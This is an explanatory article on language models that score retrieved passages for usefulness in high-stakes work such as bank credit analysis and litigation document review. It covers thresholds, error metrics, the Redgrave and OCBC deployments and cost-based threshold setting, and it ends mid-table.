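# Language models as judges of passage usefulness in high-stakes document analysis: thresholds, bias and reliability

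## How a language model scores a passage for usefulness

Some software searches long documents to help someone make a decision. It retrieves short passages, and a large language model scores each one for usefulness, meaning how much it would help with the decision. Passages that score at or above a threshold go to a person, or to a second model that drafts an answer, and the software drops the rest. Researchers call the language model that scores the passages a judge.

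### From documents to candidate passages

Most such systems use a design called retrieval-augmented generation. A language model's training data will not include a company's internal accounts or last week's correspondence, so the software supplies that text with each question. A program first splits the documents into passages, often about a paragraph long, and indexes them. A search engine then selects candidate passages for each query, and a model or a human analyst works from those instead of the whole file.

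The search usually uses either keywords or embeddings. Keyword search counts how often the query's words occur in a passage, gives rare words more weight and corrects for passage length. Embedding search uses a neural network to turn each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then measures how close each passage's embedding is to the query's. Keyword search works well for exact technical terms and embedding search for paraphrases, and many systems combine their results.

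Both methods measure how closely a passage resembles the query, which is a poor guide to whether the passage helps answer it. *UsefulBench* (Schimanski, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2026) gives the example query "What are the firm's CO2 emissions?" A company's sustainability report may have pages on why emissions matter, how the firm defines them and where they come from. Those pages resemble the query but don't answer it, and the figure that does may be in a table row that shares hardly a word with the question.

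Search can also miss a useful passage. *Why Large Language Models can Secretly Outperform Embedding Similarity in Information Retrieval* (Benescu and de Jong, 2026) gives the example of a web user who wanted to know the difference between a McDouble and a double cheeseburger. One passage opens with "One slice of cheese instead of two", which answers the question, yet its embedding similarity to the query was only 0.43 out of a maximum of 1. A judge that reviews the candidates after the search can discard the prose about why emissions matter, but it cannot recover a passage that the search never found.

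### Relevance and usefulness

Relevance here means how closely a passage relates to the subject of a query. Usefulness, which much of the research literature calls utility, means how much the passage helps to answer the query or make the decision.

How often relevance and usefulness differ depends on the documents. In *UsefulBench*, three professional sustainability analysts read 15 company reports and graded passages from 0 to 2, once for relevance and once for usefulness. Of 1,061 pairs of query and passage, 400 got the top grade on both. Another 243 were highly relevant but only partly useful. Nine were highly relevant but not useful, such as a Microsoft sentence about building devices with less waste and carbon impact, which contains the right keywords but no information about what the company did. In 22 cases, the passage was fully useful but only moderately relevant. For example, one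 company gave hard numbers on a project supporting women in India, while the query concerned equal opportunity among its own staff. The analysts were looking for useful material when they picked these passages, so the share of relevant passages that aren't useful is probably larger in a whole report.

The distinction is much older than language models. Saracevic (2007) traces it to 1959, when Brian Vickery separated relevance to a user from relevance to a subject. William Cooper is the person mentioned most often. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Relevance*, credit his 1971 paper with distinguishing topical relevance from utility. Saracevic cites the same paper for a different idea, "logical relevance", and Saracevic (1996), in *Relevance reconsidered*, dates Cooper's proposal to replace relevance with utility to 1973. The 1996 essay also lists the kinds of relevance that the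 field had largely agreed on. They include topical relevance, which is judged by "aboutness", and "situational relevance or utility", which is judged by usefulness in decision making, fitness for solving the problem at hand and reduction of uncertainty.

For decades search engineers worked on topical relevance rather than usefulness because relevance is easier to label. An outsider can tell whether a text is about emissions, but judging whether it is useful requires knowing who is asking, what they already know and what they have to decide.

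With retrieval-augmented generation, the reader of the passages is now often a model. Usefulness can therefore mean either a passage's value to a person making a decision, which is what Cooper and Saracevic had in mind, or its effect on the answer a model writes. A passage that a loan officer would be glad to have may not change a model's answer if the model already learned the fact in training. A passage on the right topic may even make the answer worse, and *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* (2026) introduces a scoring scheme that counts distracting passages against a search result. The effect on an answer is easier to measure, since a researcher can compare the model's answers with and without the passage, while measuring value to a person requires asking that person.

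Most scoring prompts describe a reader and a task and ask the model to estimate how useful the text would be. The resulting usefulness score is a prediction rather than a direct measurement, so someone still has to check it against people's labels or the quality of answers.

### One scoring call, step by step

In a scoring call, the software fills a fixed template with the query and one passage and sends it to the model as a single request. The template published by Schimanski and colleagues first gives the model the role of a sustainability analyst who must rate how useful a text is for a given criterion. A few lines describing the criterion come next, followed by the passage. For "carbon footprint", the description explains that the criterion covers the measurement of a firm's greenhouse gas emissions and lists typical keywords such as "net zero".

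After the passage comes the scale, and with it the definition of usefulness:

- 0 is for text of little or no practical value, for instance a vague statement or a headline without details.
- 1 is for text that offers some context but lacks concrete details or data.
- 2 is for specific numbers, concrete achievements or detailed plans that the reader can use directly.

The model must reply with only one number, as instructed in the last line. On this scale, the paragraph about why emissions matter should get a 0 or a 1, and the emissions figure should get a 2.

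Small differences in how usefulness is defined can determine whether a vital passage is kept. *LLM-Driven Usefulness Labeling for IR Evaluation* (Dewan, Liu and Shah, 2025) presents a prompt for grading web search results from 0 to 3. A page that contains something very important along with some extra material gets a 2, and only pages that are relevant throughout get a 3. This is reasonable for ranking web pages, but in a loan file, a threshold of 3 would discard a padded paragraph that contains one vital sentence. The prompt also includes information that isn't available on a first pass through an annual report, such as how long users stayed on a page and how satisfied they were with the search.

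The model replies in text, so the software has to extract the number from it, and this sometimes fails. Benescu and de Jong asked several models for a single integer from 0 to 3 on 9,260 pairs of query and passage, and counted any reply that did not convert to such an integer as a failure. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, failed 84 times, and the smaller Llama 3.2 1B failed 8,312 times. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's leading model when they ran the test, failed 7,473 times. In the example they print, it wrote a sensible short paragraph on why the passage did not contain the definition that the query asked for, but gave no grade. A working system needs a rule for such replies, such as asking again or passing the passage to a person. If the code treats a missing number as zero, it drops the passage because of the reply's format.

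Last comes the comparison. Ng, Tee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, who describe a credit-analysis system at the Singapore bank OCBC, write the rule as an inequality: the system keeps a passage when

U ≥ T,

where U is its usefulness score and T the threshold. On a scale from 0 to 2, only two thresholds do anything. T = 2 keeps the emissions figure alone, and T = 1 lets in the background as well.

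### One passage, two passages or a whole list

The call above is pointwise, meaning the judge scores one passage at a time. In pairwise scoring, it compares two passages and picks the better one, and in listwise scoring it receives all the candidates at once. For 50 candidates, pointwise scoring takes 50 short calls, listwise scoring takes one long call, and comparing every pair takes 1,225 calls.

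A threshold needs a score that is meaningful for a single passage, which a plain ranking does not provide. If none of the fifty passages contains the emissions figure, a ranking still puts one of them first, whereas pointwise scoring can correctly give them all 0. But because a pointwise judge scores each passage separately, it cannot detect that a passage repeats another or supplies the missing half of an argument begun elsewhere.

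A compromise is to show the judge several passages and still ask for a separate score for each. *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) tested this on a related task, in which models used domain names to grade how authoritative websites were. It measured the rank correlation between the models' scores and an established measure of web authority, where 1 means the order is identical and 0 means there is no relationship. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the correlation was 0.42 when it scored sites singly, 0.67 when it scored them in a list and 0.71 when it scored them in pairs. The format made little difference for the larger Qwen3-32B, whose correlations were all between 0.74 and 0.75.

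The evidence on usefulness itself is older and more mixed. *Iterative Utility Judgment Framework via LLMs Inspired by Relevance in Philosophy* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models pick out useful passages. It scored the models by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a model finds most of the useful passages and picks few useless ones. On one collection of web searches, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 55 when it judged passages together in a list (listwise) and 50 when it judged them one at a time (pointwise). On a harder collection, two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, did slightly better pointwise. The study counted a passage as useful if assessors had given it the top grade for relevance, which is a rough stand-in for usefulness. Listwise judgments can also change with the order of the passages.

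### Written scores and token probabilities

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token can be a word, part of a word or a digit. Before producing each token, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. When a prompt asks for a score of 0, 1 or 2, the model therefore computes a probability for each score, and software with access to these probabilities can use them as well as the digit in the reply.

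Schimanski and colleagues multiply the model's digit by its probability. A 2 with probability 0.9 becomes 1.8, and a 2 with probability 0.55 becomes 1.1. This turns three coarse grades into a fine scale, and a threshold can be set anywhere along it. However, a 0 stays 0 whatever its probability. Suppose the model gives probability 0.5 to the digit 0, 0.1 to the digit 1 and 0.4 to the digit 2. The weighted score is zero, the same as for a clearly irrelevant passage. A probability-weighted average of all three digits instead gives 0 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.4 = 0.9, so the passage can still pass a threshold below 0.9. The average looks like the better choice when missed evidence is a concern.

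When a model gives the digit 2 a probability of 0.9, that is only its probability of writing a 2. None of these numbers is the probability that the passage is useful. We have to check such passages to find out whether nine in ten are useful.

### Counting the errors

*DIRAS* (Ni, Schimanski and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways a retrieval system can fail. It can leave out important information or include too much that is irrelevant. To count either kind of error, researchers need reference labels, which normally come from a person called the assessor. Suppose an assessor and a judge both review the same 100 passages.

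| | Assessor: useful | Assessor: not useful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge keeps | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Judge drops | 2 | 78 | 80 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Recall is the share of all useful passages that the judge keeps, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of kept passages that are useful, here 8 of 20, or 40%. Saracevic reports that both measures date to a 1955 proposal, which confusingly called precision "relevance". F1 combines precision and recall as twice their product divided by their sum, here 53%. Lowering the threshold can raise recall but never reduce it, and it usually reduces precision.

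The base rate, which litigation lawyers call richness, is the share of useful passages among all those scored, 10% here. It strongly affects precision. If the same judge, with the same error rates, scores 1,000 passages of which only 10 are useful, it still keeps 8 of the 10 but also keeps about 132 of the 990 useless ones. Precision falls from 40% to under 6%. A precision figure from a test set rich in useful passages is therefore a poor guide to precision on a bank's own files.

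Simple agreement is a misleading measure for the same reason. Judge and assessor agree on 86 of the 100 passages in the table, which sounds good until one notices that a judge that dropped everything would agree on 90. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce given how often each rater says "useful", and divides by the most that could remain:

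kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance).

In the table, chance agreement is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.74) / 0.26, or about 0.46. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the judge that drops every passage.

When a judge's scores are meant as probabilities, it is well calibrated if they match how often passages are useful. For example, about 80% of the passages it scores at 0.8 should be useful. Researchers often summarize calibration with the expected calibration error. They group passages by score, measure the gap in each group between the average score and the share of passages that are useful, and average the gaps, weighting each gap by the size of its group. A judge can rank passages perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. If it gives every useful passage 0.3 and every useless one 0.1, a threshold of 0.5 would reject every passage, including the useful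 ones.

### What makes a use high-stakes

A use is high-stakes when missing a single passage can change an outcome that matters to someone. The passage might be a note on a disputed guarantee that would have stopped a loan, an email that would have decided a lawsuit, or a warning about a drug interaction that would have changed a treatment. A large volume of documents does not by itself make a use high-stakes. For example, a filter that picks background reading for a newsletter can miss a fifth of the good material without harm.

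Wrongly keeping a passage can also be dangerous, because usefulness scores do not measure truth. Yao and colleagues give the example of whether drinking water with meals dilutes the gastric juices enough to affect digestion. The Mayo Clinic's page says it causes no problem, but some lifestyle blogs claim it does. A blog post making that claim could earn a high grade under most of the definitions above if it is specific and relevant.

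A careful reader may catch a wrongly kept passage because it is still on the screen. In the table, the analyst sees 20 passages and finds that 12 are useless. The two useful passages that the judge dropped are among the other 80, and the analyst has no reason to suspect that they exist. To find them, somebody would have to read the passages that the filter removed.

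## Two systems in use: bank credit analysis and litigation document review

In 2026 the Singapore bank OCBC and the American law firm Redgrave LLP each published an account of language models that select what people read. OCBC described the design of its system in detail but gave no error rates. Redgrave had an expert read a random sample of 1,000 documents, including ones the model had rejected, and published the error rates. Two outside researchers have since used the same data to dispute Redgrave's conclusions.

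### The OCBC pipeline

A corporate credit analyst has to explain changes in a borrower's financial statements, such as a doubling of inventories in a year. The explanation may be anywhere in annual reports and industry reports that run to hundreds of pages, sometimes in more than one language. Ng and colleagues built their system to find such explanations. All its models are open-source and run on the bank's own machines, so client data stays inside the bank.

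The software first divides each document into sections, following its layout, and stores the document name, section title and page number with each one. When an analyst enters a query, the software adds the financial statement that the query concerns. It then narrows down the passages in four steps:

1. A keyword search returns its 50 best passages, and an embedding search that works across languages returns its own 50 best. The system pools the two sets, which gives between 50 and 100 candidates, depending on how many passages both searches found.
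2. A small language model answers two yes/no questions about each candidate: whether it is relevant to the query, and whether it offers supporting evidence. Only passages with a yes to both go on.
3. A larger model gives each remaining passage a usefulness score for the credit decision.
4. The system keeps the passages that score at or above the threshold.

The small model saves computing time because the larger one doesn't have to score boilerplate and legal notices. When a passage passes, the system extracts the text with its headings and lists intact. It pulls single rows or cells out of simple tables. If a table has merged cells or several layers of headers, the system keeps it whole and gives the document and page so the analyst can check the figure by hand.

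The bank can adjust the threshold. Ng and colleagues recommend a low one for exploratory queries, where the analyst wants broad coverage, and a high one for targeted queries, where a few concise pieces of evidence are enough. But missing a passage can do the most harm on a targeted query. An analyst who asks whether the borrower has guaranteed a subsidiary's debts needs the one footnote that mentions the guarantee, and a high threshold could remove that footnote if its wording is vague. The recommendation reflects how much the analyst wants to read but not the harm a missed passage would do, which is the starting point in decision theory.

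Lowering the final score's threshold cannot recover passages that an earlier step lost. If, for example, the searches find 95% of the useful passages, the small model passes 90% of those, and the final score keeps 90% of what remains, recall for the whole pipeline is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 77%. Setting the threshold to the bottom of the scale would raise recall only to 85.5%. The small model's two yes/no questions have no threshold that could be lowered to recover the passages it rejects.

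### What OCBC has reported

More than 800 analysts use the system, and Ng and colleagues report that it cut document review from several hours to about three minutes. They also tested it on queries that reflect real underwriting work, using labels from the bank's credit analysts, and found that it retrieved passages "significantly" better than a simple search.

They give no figure for that improvement. Their paper doesn't report recall, precision or a count of errors, and it omits the threshold the bank uses, the scale of the usefulness score and the names of the models. They all work for the bank and explain that the documents are confidential. That is a good reason to withhold the documents and the labels, but a recall figure would reveal nothing about any borrower.

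The time saving is weak evidence of accuracy. Nobody can read hundreds of pages in three minutes, so the analysts must be relying on the filter for nearly everything they see. The saving would be just as large if the filter dropped a third of the useful passages. Wide use isn't much better as evidence of recall, since analysts can't complain about passages they never saw. The deployment does show that a bank can run this kind of scoring on its own hardware, under strict data rules, for hundreds of people.

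OCBC already has the material for a better test, because the system stores every candidate passage, filtering decision and score. A senior analyst could read a random sample of 300 rejected passages. If none were useful, the bank could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all rejected passages are useful. But if the system rejects 80 passages per query, a 1% rate could still lose nearly one useful passage per query, on average.

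### How lawyers review documents for a lawsuit

In a US lawsuit, each side has to hand over documents the other side requests. Lawyers call a document responsive if it falls within the request. In a large case, junior lawyers on temporary contracts usually make the first pass through hundreds of thousands of emails, memos and reports. They read each document and label it responsive or not, which lawyers call coding.

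Since the 2010s, many teams have used technology-assisted review (TAR) to reduce the amount of reading. In a common form, called active learning, a statistical classifier learns from the reviewers' coding as they work and keeps moving the documents most likely to be responsive to the front of the queue. The reviewers stop when the queue seems to have no responsive documents left. The classifier learns only from examples and takes no instructions.

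Newer tools use a language model instead. A lawyer writes the review instructions as a prompt, and the model labels every document, with reasons and citations to the text. This is the judge described in the previous section, except that it scores whole documents rather than passages. One such tool is aiR for Review, from the legal software company Relativity, which also sells an active-learning tool.

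### The Redgrave comparison

Redgrave compared Relativity's two tools in a working paper of June 2026. The test documents were records from the drug manufacturer Mallinckrodt, held in a public archive of opioid-industry records. Robinson (2026) describes the set-up in *Waterloo and Elevate researchers say Redgrave's aiR study compared two different tasks*. A document counted as responsive only if it contained evidence that a company had complied with, violated or recklessly disregarded federal rules on how drug companies market their products. This standard is closer to usefulness than to relevance, because a document entirely about opioid sales could still fail it.

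Ray Mangum of Redgrave wrote the prompt for aiR and revised it 43 times over about 18 hours, then ran it once across all 45,004 documents. For the comparison, 24 reviewers from the review company Cimplifi spent about 1,123 hours coding 34,409 documents in the order set by active learning. They later coded the remaining 10,595, which the classifier had ranked below its cutoff. The reviewers did not know that they were part of a study, according to Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026).

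Kevin Reiss, a lawyer at Redgrave and a co-author of the paper, then read 1,000 documents picked at random from the whole collection, without seeing how either method had labelled them. Reiss judged 73 responsive. Of these, aiR had found 64, and the managed review, in which reviewers worked with active learning, had found 47.

The other counts can be calculated from the published percentages. With a precision of 28.6%, aiR must have flagged about 224 of the 1,000 documents (64 divided by 0.286). The same calculation for the managed review gives 120.

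| In the sample of 1,000 documents | aiR | Managed review |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as responsive | 224 | 120 |
| Flagged, and the expert agreed | 64 | 47 |
| Flagged, but the expert disagreed | 160 | 73 |
| Responsive but missed | 9 | 26 |
| Recall | 87.7% | 64.4% |
| Precision | 28.6% | 39.2% |

aiR found 17 more responsive documents than the managed review but also raised 87 more false alarms, or about five for each extra responsive document. Across the whole collection, aiR would have missed about 400 responsive documents and the managed review almost 1,200. These estimates are rough because they rest on only 73 responsive documents. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 77.9% to 94.2% for aiR's recall and 52.3% to 75.3% for the managed review's. The intervals don't overlap, so the difference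 is unlikely to be due to chance.

Whether one more responsive document is worth five false alarms depends on the case. Robert Keeling, a managing partner of Redgrave and the paper's first author, argues in a summary published by Conventus Law that it is worth it in many high-stakes matters, because the missed document may be the one that changes the strategy. F1 gives recall and precision equal weight and ranks the managed review (49%) above aiR (43%), which is a reason not to use it to choose a filter when missed evidence is the main worry.

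Keeling also reports elusion, a standard measure in litigation of the share of rejected documents that are responsive. It was 1% for aiR and 3% for the managed review. These figures are low partly because few of the documents were responsive. A review that rejected every document would have an elusion of only 7.3%.

The most widely repeated claim is the saving in labour. Relativity's *Putting Gen AI to the Test* advertises a 98% reduction in review hours, from the reviewers' 1,123 to Mangum's 18. But the 18 hours don't include reading the documents aiR flagged, which Keeling describes as going on to potential human review. aiR would flag about 10,000 documents across the whole collection, and reading them at the reviewers' pace of roughly 31 an hour would take about 330 hours. That would reduce the saving to around 69%, which is still large.

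Several of the people involved had an interest in the result. The prompt writer and the expert who marked the results worked for the same firm and wrote the paper together. Relativity, which calls the study independent, sells aiR and published Keeling's summary on its own blog as *Results Are In*. Cimplifi calls its role neutral but sells review services that use such tools. Redgrave took some precautions. The expert worked blind, and the authors counted close calls against aiR.

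### Why the reviewers' own check reported 100%

The managed review first passed its own quality check, with a reported recall of 100%. Its true recall, measured against the expert's sample, was 64%. The legal-technology analyst Neil Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, considers this the result to remember from the study.

When the reviewers reach the cutoff, they sample the documents below it, which the classifier has set aside as probably not responsive. If they find nothing responsive in the sample, they conclude that they have found everything. This check is standard, and courts accept it. It can detect a responsive document that the classifier ranked too low, but not one that the classifier ranked high and a reviewer wrongly rejected, because it treats the reviewers' coding as correct. The wrong rejection also becomes a training example for the classifier, which then ranks similar documents lower.

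The reviewers caused most of the losses in this review. Cormack and Grossman calculate that the documents ranked above the cutoff included 71 of the 73 responsive ones (97.2%), so the classifier lost two. The reviewers saw at least 24 others and rejected them.

A passage filter can have the same blind spot. If a bank tests its judge by rerunning it on the rejected passages, or by using a similar model with the same prompt, the test will mostly repeat the judge's mistakes and count them as correct rejections. Redgrave's random sample avoided this because it included both kept and rejected documents, and someone outside the review team coded it without seeing the earlier labels.

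### Disagreement among reviewers

Calling a disagreement with the expert a "mistake" assumes that the expert was right. Litigation research usually measures agreement between two reviewers by overlap, which is the number of documents both call responsive divided by the number at least one calls responsive. The overlap between the expert and the contract reviewers was 47 out of 146, or 0.32. They agreed on 90% of the sample, but almost all of that agreement was on documents neither thought responsive. Cohen's kappa, calculated from the same counts, is about 0.44. It is lower for the expert and aiR, at about 0.36, because aiR flagged so many more documents.

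An overlap of 0.32 is ordinary for this work. Cormack and Grossman collect earlier results for comparison. In one experiment, pairs of retired analysts had overlaps of 0.30 and 0.35. When two teams re-reviewed documents from a US Justice Department merger inquiry, their overlap with the original review was only about 0.16. When a state archivist coded the same records twice, the overlap between his two codings was 0.60 to 0.81, depending on the category.

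These figures limit what a recall percentage can mean. If 24 contract lawyers read the legal standard more narrowly than the expert does, their recall against the expert will be low even if they apply their own reading perfectly. Cormack and Grossman suggest that this may partly explain the gap between aiR and the managed review. The expert and the prompt writer were colleagues, and a prompt revised 43 times presumably conveys its writer's idea of responsiveness quite precisely.

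This could be an advantage for a law firm, because one lawyer's reading of the standard goes into the prompt and the model applies it to every document, while a large team has to learn it from a briefing. In that case, the high recall would show that the model followed its instructions, not that it reads documents better than lawyers do. A second expert from another firm could have helped separate the two explanations by coding the same 1,000 documents.

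### Comparing the tools on the same task

Cormack and Grossman's main objection is that the two reviews counted found documents differently. In the managed review, a document counted as found only if a contract reviewer had also coded it responsive, whereas in the aiR review the model's label was final. They call the first kind of review filtered and the second unfiltered, and they recalculated recall for aiR and Relativity's active-learning tool (RAL) on the same basis.

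| Who makes the final call | Recall of aiR | Recall of RAL |
|---|---|---|
| As Redgrave compared them | 87.7% (the model) | 64.4% (the reviewers) |
| The reviewers, for both tools | 59.5% | 64.4% |
| The tool, for both tools | 87.7% | 97.2% |

They conclude that aiR is comparable but not superior to the older tool on either task. The Redgrave paper had earlier made a similar point about its own 64% figure. According to Robinson, it describes the figure as the product of the reviewers, the vendor's checks and the calibration process together, "not a property of the algorithm in isolation."

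The recalculated figures are less decisive than they look. When the reviewers make the final decision, no tool can score above 64.4%, because the reviewers accepted only 47 of the 73 responsive documents in the entire sample. RAL reached that limit by sending them nearly every document, so aiR could at best have tied with it.

When the tool's decision is final, RAL reaches 97.2% recall by accepting all 34,409 documents above its cutoff, which is 76% of the collection. A random selection of that size would have a recall of about 76%. By comparison, aiR flagged only 22% of the sample. Cormack and Grossman acknowledge that a court would probably consider a review that accepts so many documents disproportionate.

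A third method, a scalable form of continuous active learning called S-CAL, gives their conclusion better support. Reviewers code a fixed number of documents, here 2,000, and S-CAL then ranks all the rest without further help. The 2,000 included none of the expert's sample. Cormack and Grossman ran S-CAL 20 times and plotted how many responsive documents it had found after any given number of documents. On average, the curve passed close to aiR's results, within the margin of sampling error. So a classifier using decade-old methods did about as well as the language model when neither had a human filter.

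S-CAL also agreed with the expert slightly more than the reviewers who trained it did (an overlap of 0.36 against 0.32). A plausible reason is that a classifier learns the general pattern in its training labels and does not reproduce some of the one-off errors.

Cormack and Grossman also have a stake in this, because they introduced continuous active learning in 2014 and S-CAL in 2016, and their paper recommends both over the newer tool. Robinson lists a third author, Jeremy Pickens, who works for the legal services company Elevate. Elevate (2026) reports that Pickens, discussing the study that August, argued that sampling and validation matter more to a defensible result than the choice of technology.

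S-CAL and aiR are closer in cost than the reanalysis suggests. Once the documents are converted to numbers, which takes less than an hour, S-CAL runs in eight seconds on an ordinary computer. Relativity declined to tell the researchers what extra use of aiR would cost. But S-CAL needs people to code 2,000 documents first, which would take about 65 hours at the contract reviewers' pace, compared with 18 hours for the prompt, though each hour would cost less because the reviewers were junior.

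Redgrave's result shows only that a well-tested prompt found more of the documents one expert considered responsive than a team of contract reviewers did. The further claim that language models outperform active learning does not follow from the data.

### Two cutoffs

The reanalysis also shows that a judge that gives only a few coarse grades leaves little choice of cutoff. The labels from aiR include "highly responsive", "responsive" and "marginal", as well as "error", presumably for documents that the tool could not process. Cormack and Grossman found only two workable cutoffs. The strict cutoff keeps the top two grades. The liberal cutoff adds "marginal" and "error" and produces the headline recall of 88%.

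The choice of cutoff greatly affects how closely aiR agrees with the expert. At the liberal cutoff, their overlap was 0.28, lower than the contract reviewers' 0.32. At the strict cutoff it was 0.42, higher than for the reviewers or S-CAL. Someone who was more worried about missing a document would still choose the liberal cutoff.

aiR has no intermediate cutoffs, and its liberal cutoff sets the upper limit on recall. A legal team that needed 95% recall could not get it from this prompt without accepting documents that aiR had labelled not responsive. With a ranking such as S-CAL's, the team can go as far down the list as it likes, and can always reach 100% recall by including every document. More usefully, S-CAL estimates its own recall at each point in the list. Teams that use a language model can get a similar estimate from labelled examples, provided that the model's scores are fine enough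 to offer a choice of cutoffs.

### Other documents, other results

Redgrave studied one legal matter, with one review team and one prompt. Cormack and Grossman list these limits and add that the opioid litigation has been in the news for years. A language model has probably learned a good deal about the industry's marketing from its training data, but it would have no such background knowledge for a private company's loan file. Redgrave has kept its prompts confidential, so nobody else can run them on other documents.

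The two sides also disagree about the effect of the base rate. The Redgrave study aimed for a collection in which 20% to 25% of documents were responsive, but only 7.3% were. Keeling says that precision tends to be low when responsive documents are rare, which is true if a tool's error rates stay the same. But Cormack and Grossman point to a 2009 evaluation on 569,034 emails in which the base rates were far lower, from 0.3% to 1.5%. The best technology-assisted reviews in that evaluation had precision between 67% and 88% and recall between 69% and 87%. So a method that separates responsive from non-responsive documents well enough can be precise even at a low base rate. The tasks were different, though, and the opioid standard may be harder to apply.

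If Keeling is right, precision could also be worse in practice than in the test. The 45,004 documents were a small, non-random part of a collection of 1.4 million, and Cormack and Grossman note that responsive documents may be rarer in the rest. But automatic labelling has an advantage in a collection that large, because the work of writing a prompt or training S-CAL stays the same regardless of size, while the hours in a managed review could grow roughly tenfold.

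### When the expert read the model's reasons

After finishing the blind review, Reiss re-reviewed 151 documents that he had coded not responsive but aiR had flagged. This time he could see the model's reasons and citations. He changed ten to responsive and, as Cameron reports, moved six more to borderline.

Keeling sees this as a benefit because the tool flagged documents that a careful lawyer had missed. He also points out that the expert kept to his original decision in most cases, and so was not simply deferring to the model. If all ten changes were right, the sample contained at least 83 responsive documents, and the expert had found 73 of them (88%) on his own. aiR's recall, measured against the expert, was also 88%.

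Cameron objects that the study cannot show whether the model's reasons were right or merely convincing, because no second expert reviewed the ten documents. The reasons were fluent and full of citations, and people tend to check polished work less carefully, which is known as automation bias.

In the second look, the expert also reconsidered only documents that aiR had flagged, so any change to responsive would improve aiR's score. Nobody showed him the model's reasons for rejecting the nine responsive documents it missed, to see whether he would reclassify any of them as not responsive. The ten changes would raise aiR's recall from 64 of 73 (88%) to 74 of 83 (89%), and its precision from 29% to 33%.

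Some of the calls might also have changed without any reasons from the model. The archivist in the earlier study disagreed with himself on a fair number of records when he reviewed them a second time. Redgrave could have found out how much the reasons contributed by mixing in documents for a second reading with no explanation attached. Cameron proposes a fuller experiment, with reasons for and against responsiveness and a second, independent expert to check the first expert's calls.

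When a system shows the model's reasons next to its selection, an analyst may read them before reading the passage. The analyst's agreement is then weaker evidence that the passage is useful. The simplest precaution is to have the expert code every document before seeing anything from the model, as Redgrave did in its main test.

### Error rates in live cases

Redgrave's study used public documents. When a company uses the same tool in a real lawsuit, the other side may never learn how much the tool missed. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) describes an antitrust case, *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, in which LinkedIn used aiR to choose the documents it would hand over. LinkedIn first used 25 search strings to narrow the files of 19 people, then ran aiR only on the remaining documents.

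The plaintiffs asked the court to make LinkedIn run aiR on all the files and disclose more about its accuracy, including estimates of elusion. On June 30, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused both requests. LinkedIn had already disclosed what the agreed rules for technology-assisted review required, and the plaintiffs had not shown any specific deficiency in what it produced. The law firm Arnold & Porter thinks this is the right result because a language model is one more predictive engine within an established process, and the court is concerned with whether the whole process is reasonable.

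Under the ruling, the receiving side has to point to a specific gap before it can see the error estimates, but most evidence of a gap would be in documents it doesn't have. Even an elusion estimate might have been less useful to the plaintiffs than they hoped. If LinkedIn had sampled only the documents that aiR rejected, the estimate would have missed any responsive documents that the 25 search strings had already removed.

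## How the cost of errors should set the threshold

A bank or law firm that knew its filter's error rates exactly would still have to choose a threshold. It could use decision theory to do this, by comparing the cost of missing a useful passage with the cost of reading a useless one.

### The break-even probability

Let c_f be the cost of reading a useless passage and c_m the cost of missing a useful one, and suppose a passage has probability p of being useful. Keeping it is a mistake only if it turns out to be useless, so the expected cost of keeping it is (1 − p) × c_f. The expected cost of dropping it is p × c_m. Keeping is cheaper when

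p > c_f / (c_f + c_m).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the break-even probability is 50%. It falls to 1/11, or about 9%, if a miss does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, and to 1% if it does 99 times as much. So when misses are much more harmful than false alarms, a system should keep many passages that are probably useless.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the rule in a general form and applies it to card fraud. In that example, a bank loses the full amount if it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2% on a legitimate one. Refusing a payment gains $20 if it was fraudulent and costs $20 in annoyance if it was legitimate. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 payment once the probability of fraud passes about 4%, but a $100 payment only above about 15%. Similarly, *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in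 medicine* describes how doctors may treat malaria when it is not very probable, but want near certainty before they start chemotherapy.

Search researchers have used the rule for decades. *The TREC 2002 Filtering Track Report* (Robertson and Soboroff, 2002) describes a contest in which systems earned two points for each relevant news story they retrieved and lost one for each irrelevant story. The best policy was to retrieve any story with a probability of relevance above 0.33, which is 1 / (1 + 2).

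The threshold depends only on the ratio between the cost of reading a useless passage and the cost of missing a useful one, but Elkan warns against measuring the two from different baselines. Useful passages also take time to read, so the cost of missing one is the loss it would have prevented minus the cost of reading it. If reading any passage costs $1 and a useful one would prevent a $15 loss, missing it has a net cost of $14. The break-even probability that a passage is useful is then 1/15, or about 7%.

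Those figures come from a real case. Oard, Sebastiani and Vinjumur (2018), in *Jointly Minimizing the Expected Costs of Review for Responsiveness and Privilege*, asked three experts in litigation review to each put dollar values on the errors in a case they knew. Having a junior reviewer read a document cost $1 in all three cases, while wrongly withholding a responsive document cost $15, $8 and $1. The break-even probabilities are 7%, 12.5% and 100%. In the third case, reading a document costs as much as the mistake it might prevent, so on these two figures reading would never save money.

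### An example with 1,000 passages

Suppose a judge scores 1,000 passages, of which 50 are useful. The table compares a low threshold, a high threshold and no filter. The last three rows give the total cost of errors, with one false alarm as the unit.

| | No filter | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful passages kept | 50 | 45 | 30 |
| Useless passages kept | 950 | 190 | 38 |
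| Recall | 100% | 90% | 60% |
| Precision | 5% | 19% | 44% |
| Cost if a miss equals 5 false alarms | 950 | 215 | 138 |
| Cost if a miss equals 20 false alarms | 950 | 290 | 438 |
| Cost if a miss equals 200 false alarms | 950 | 1,190 | 4,038 |

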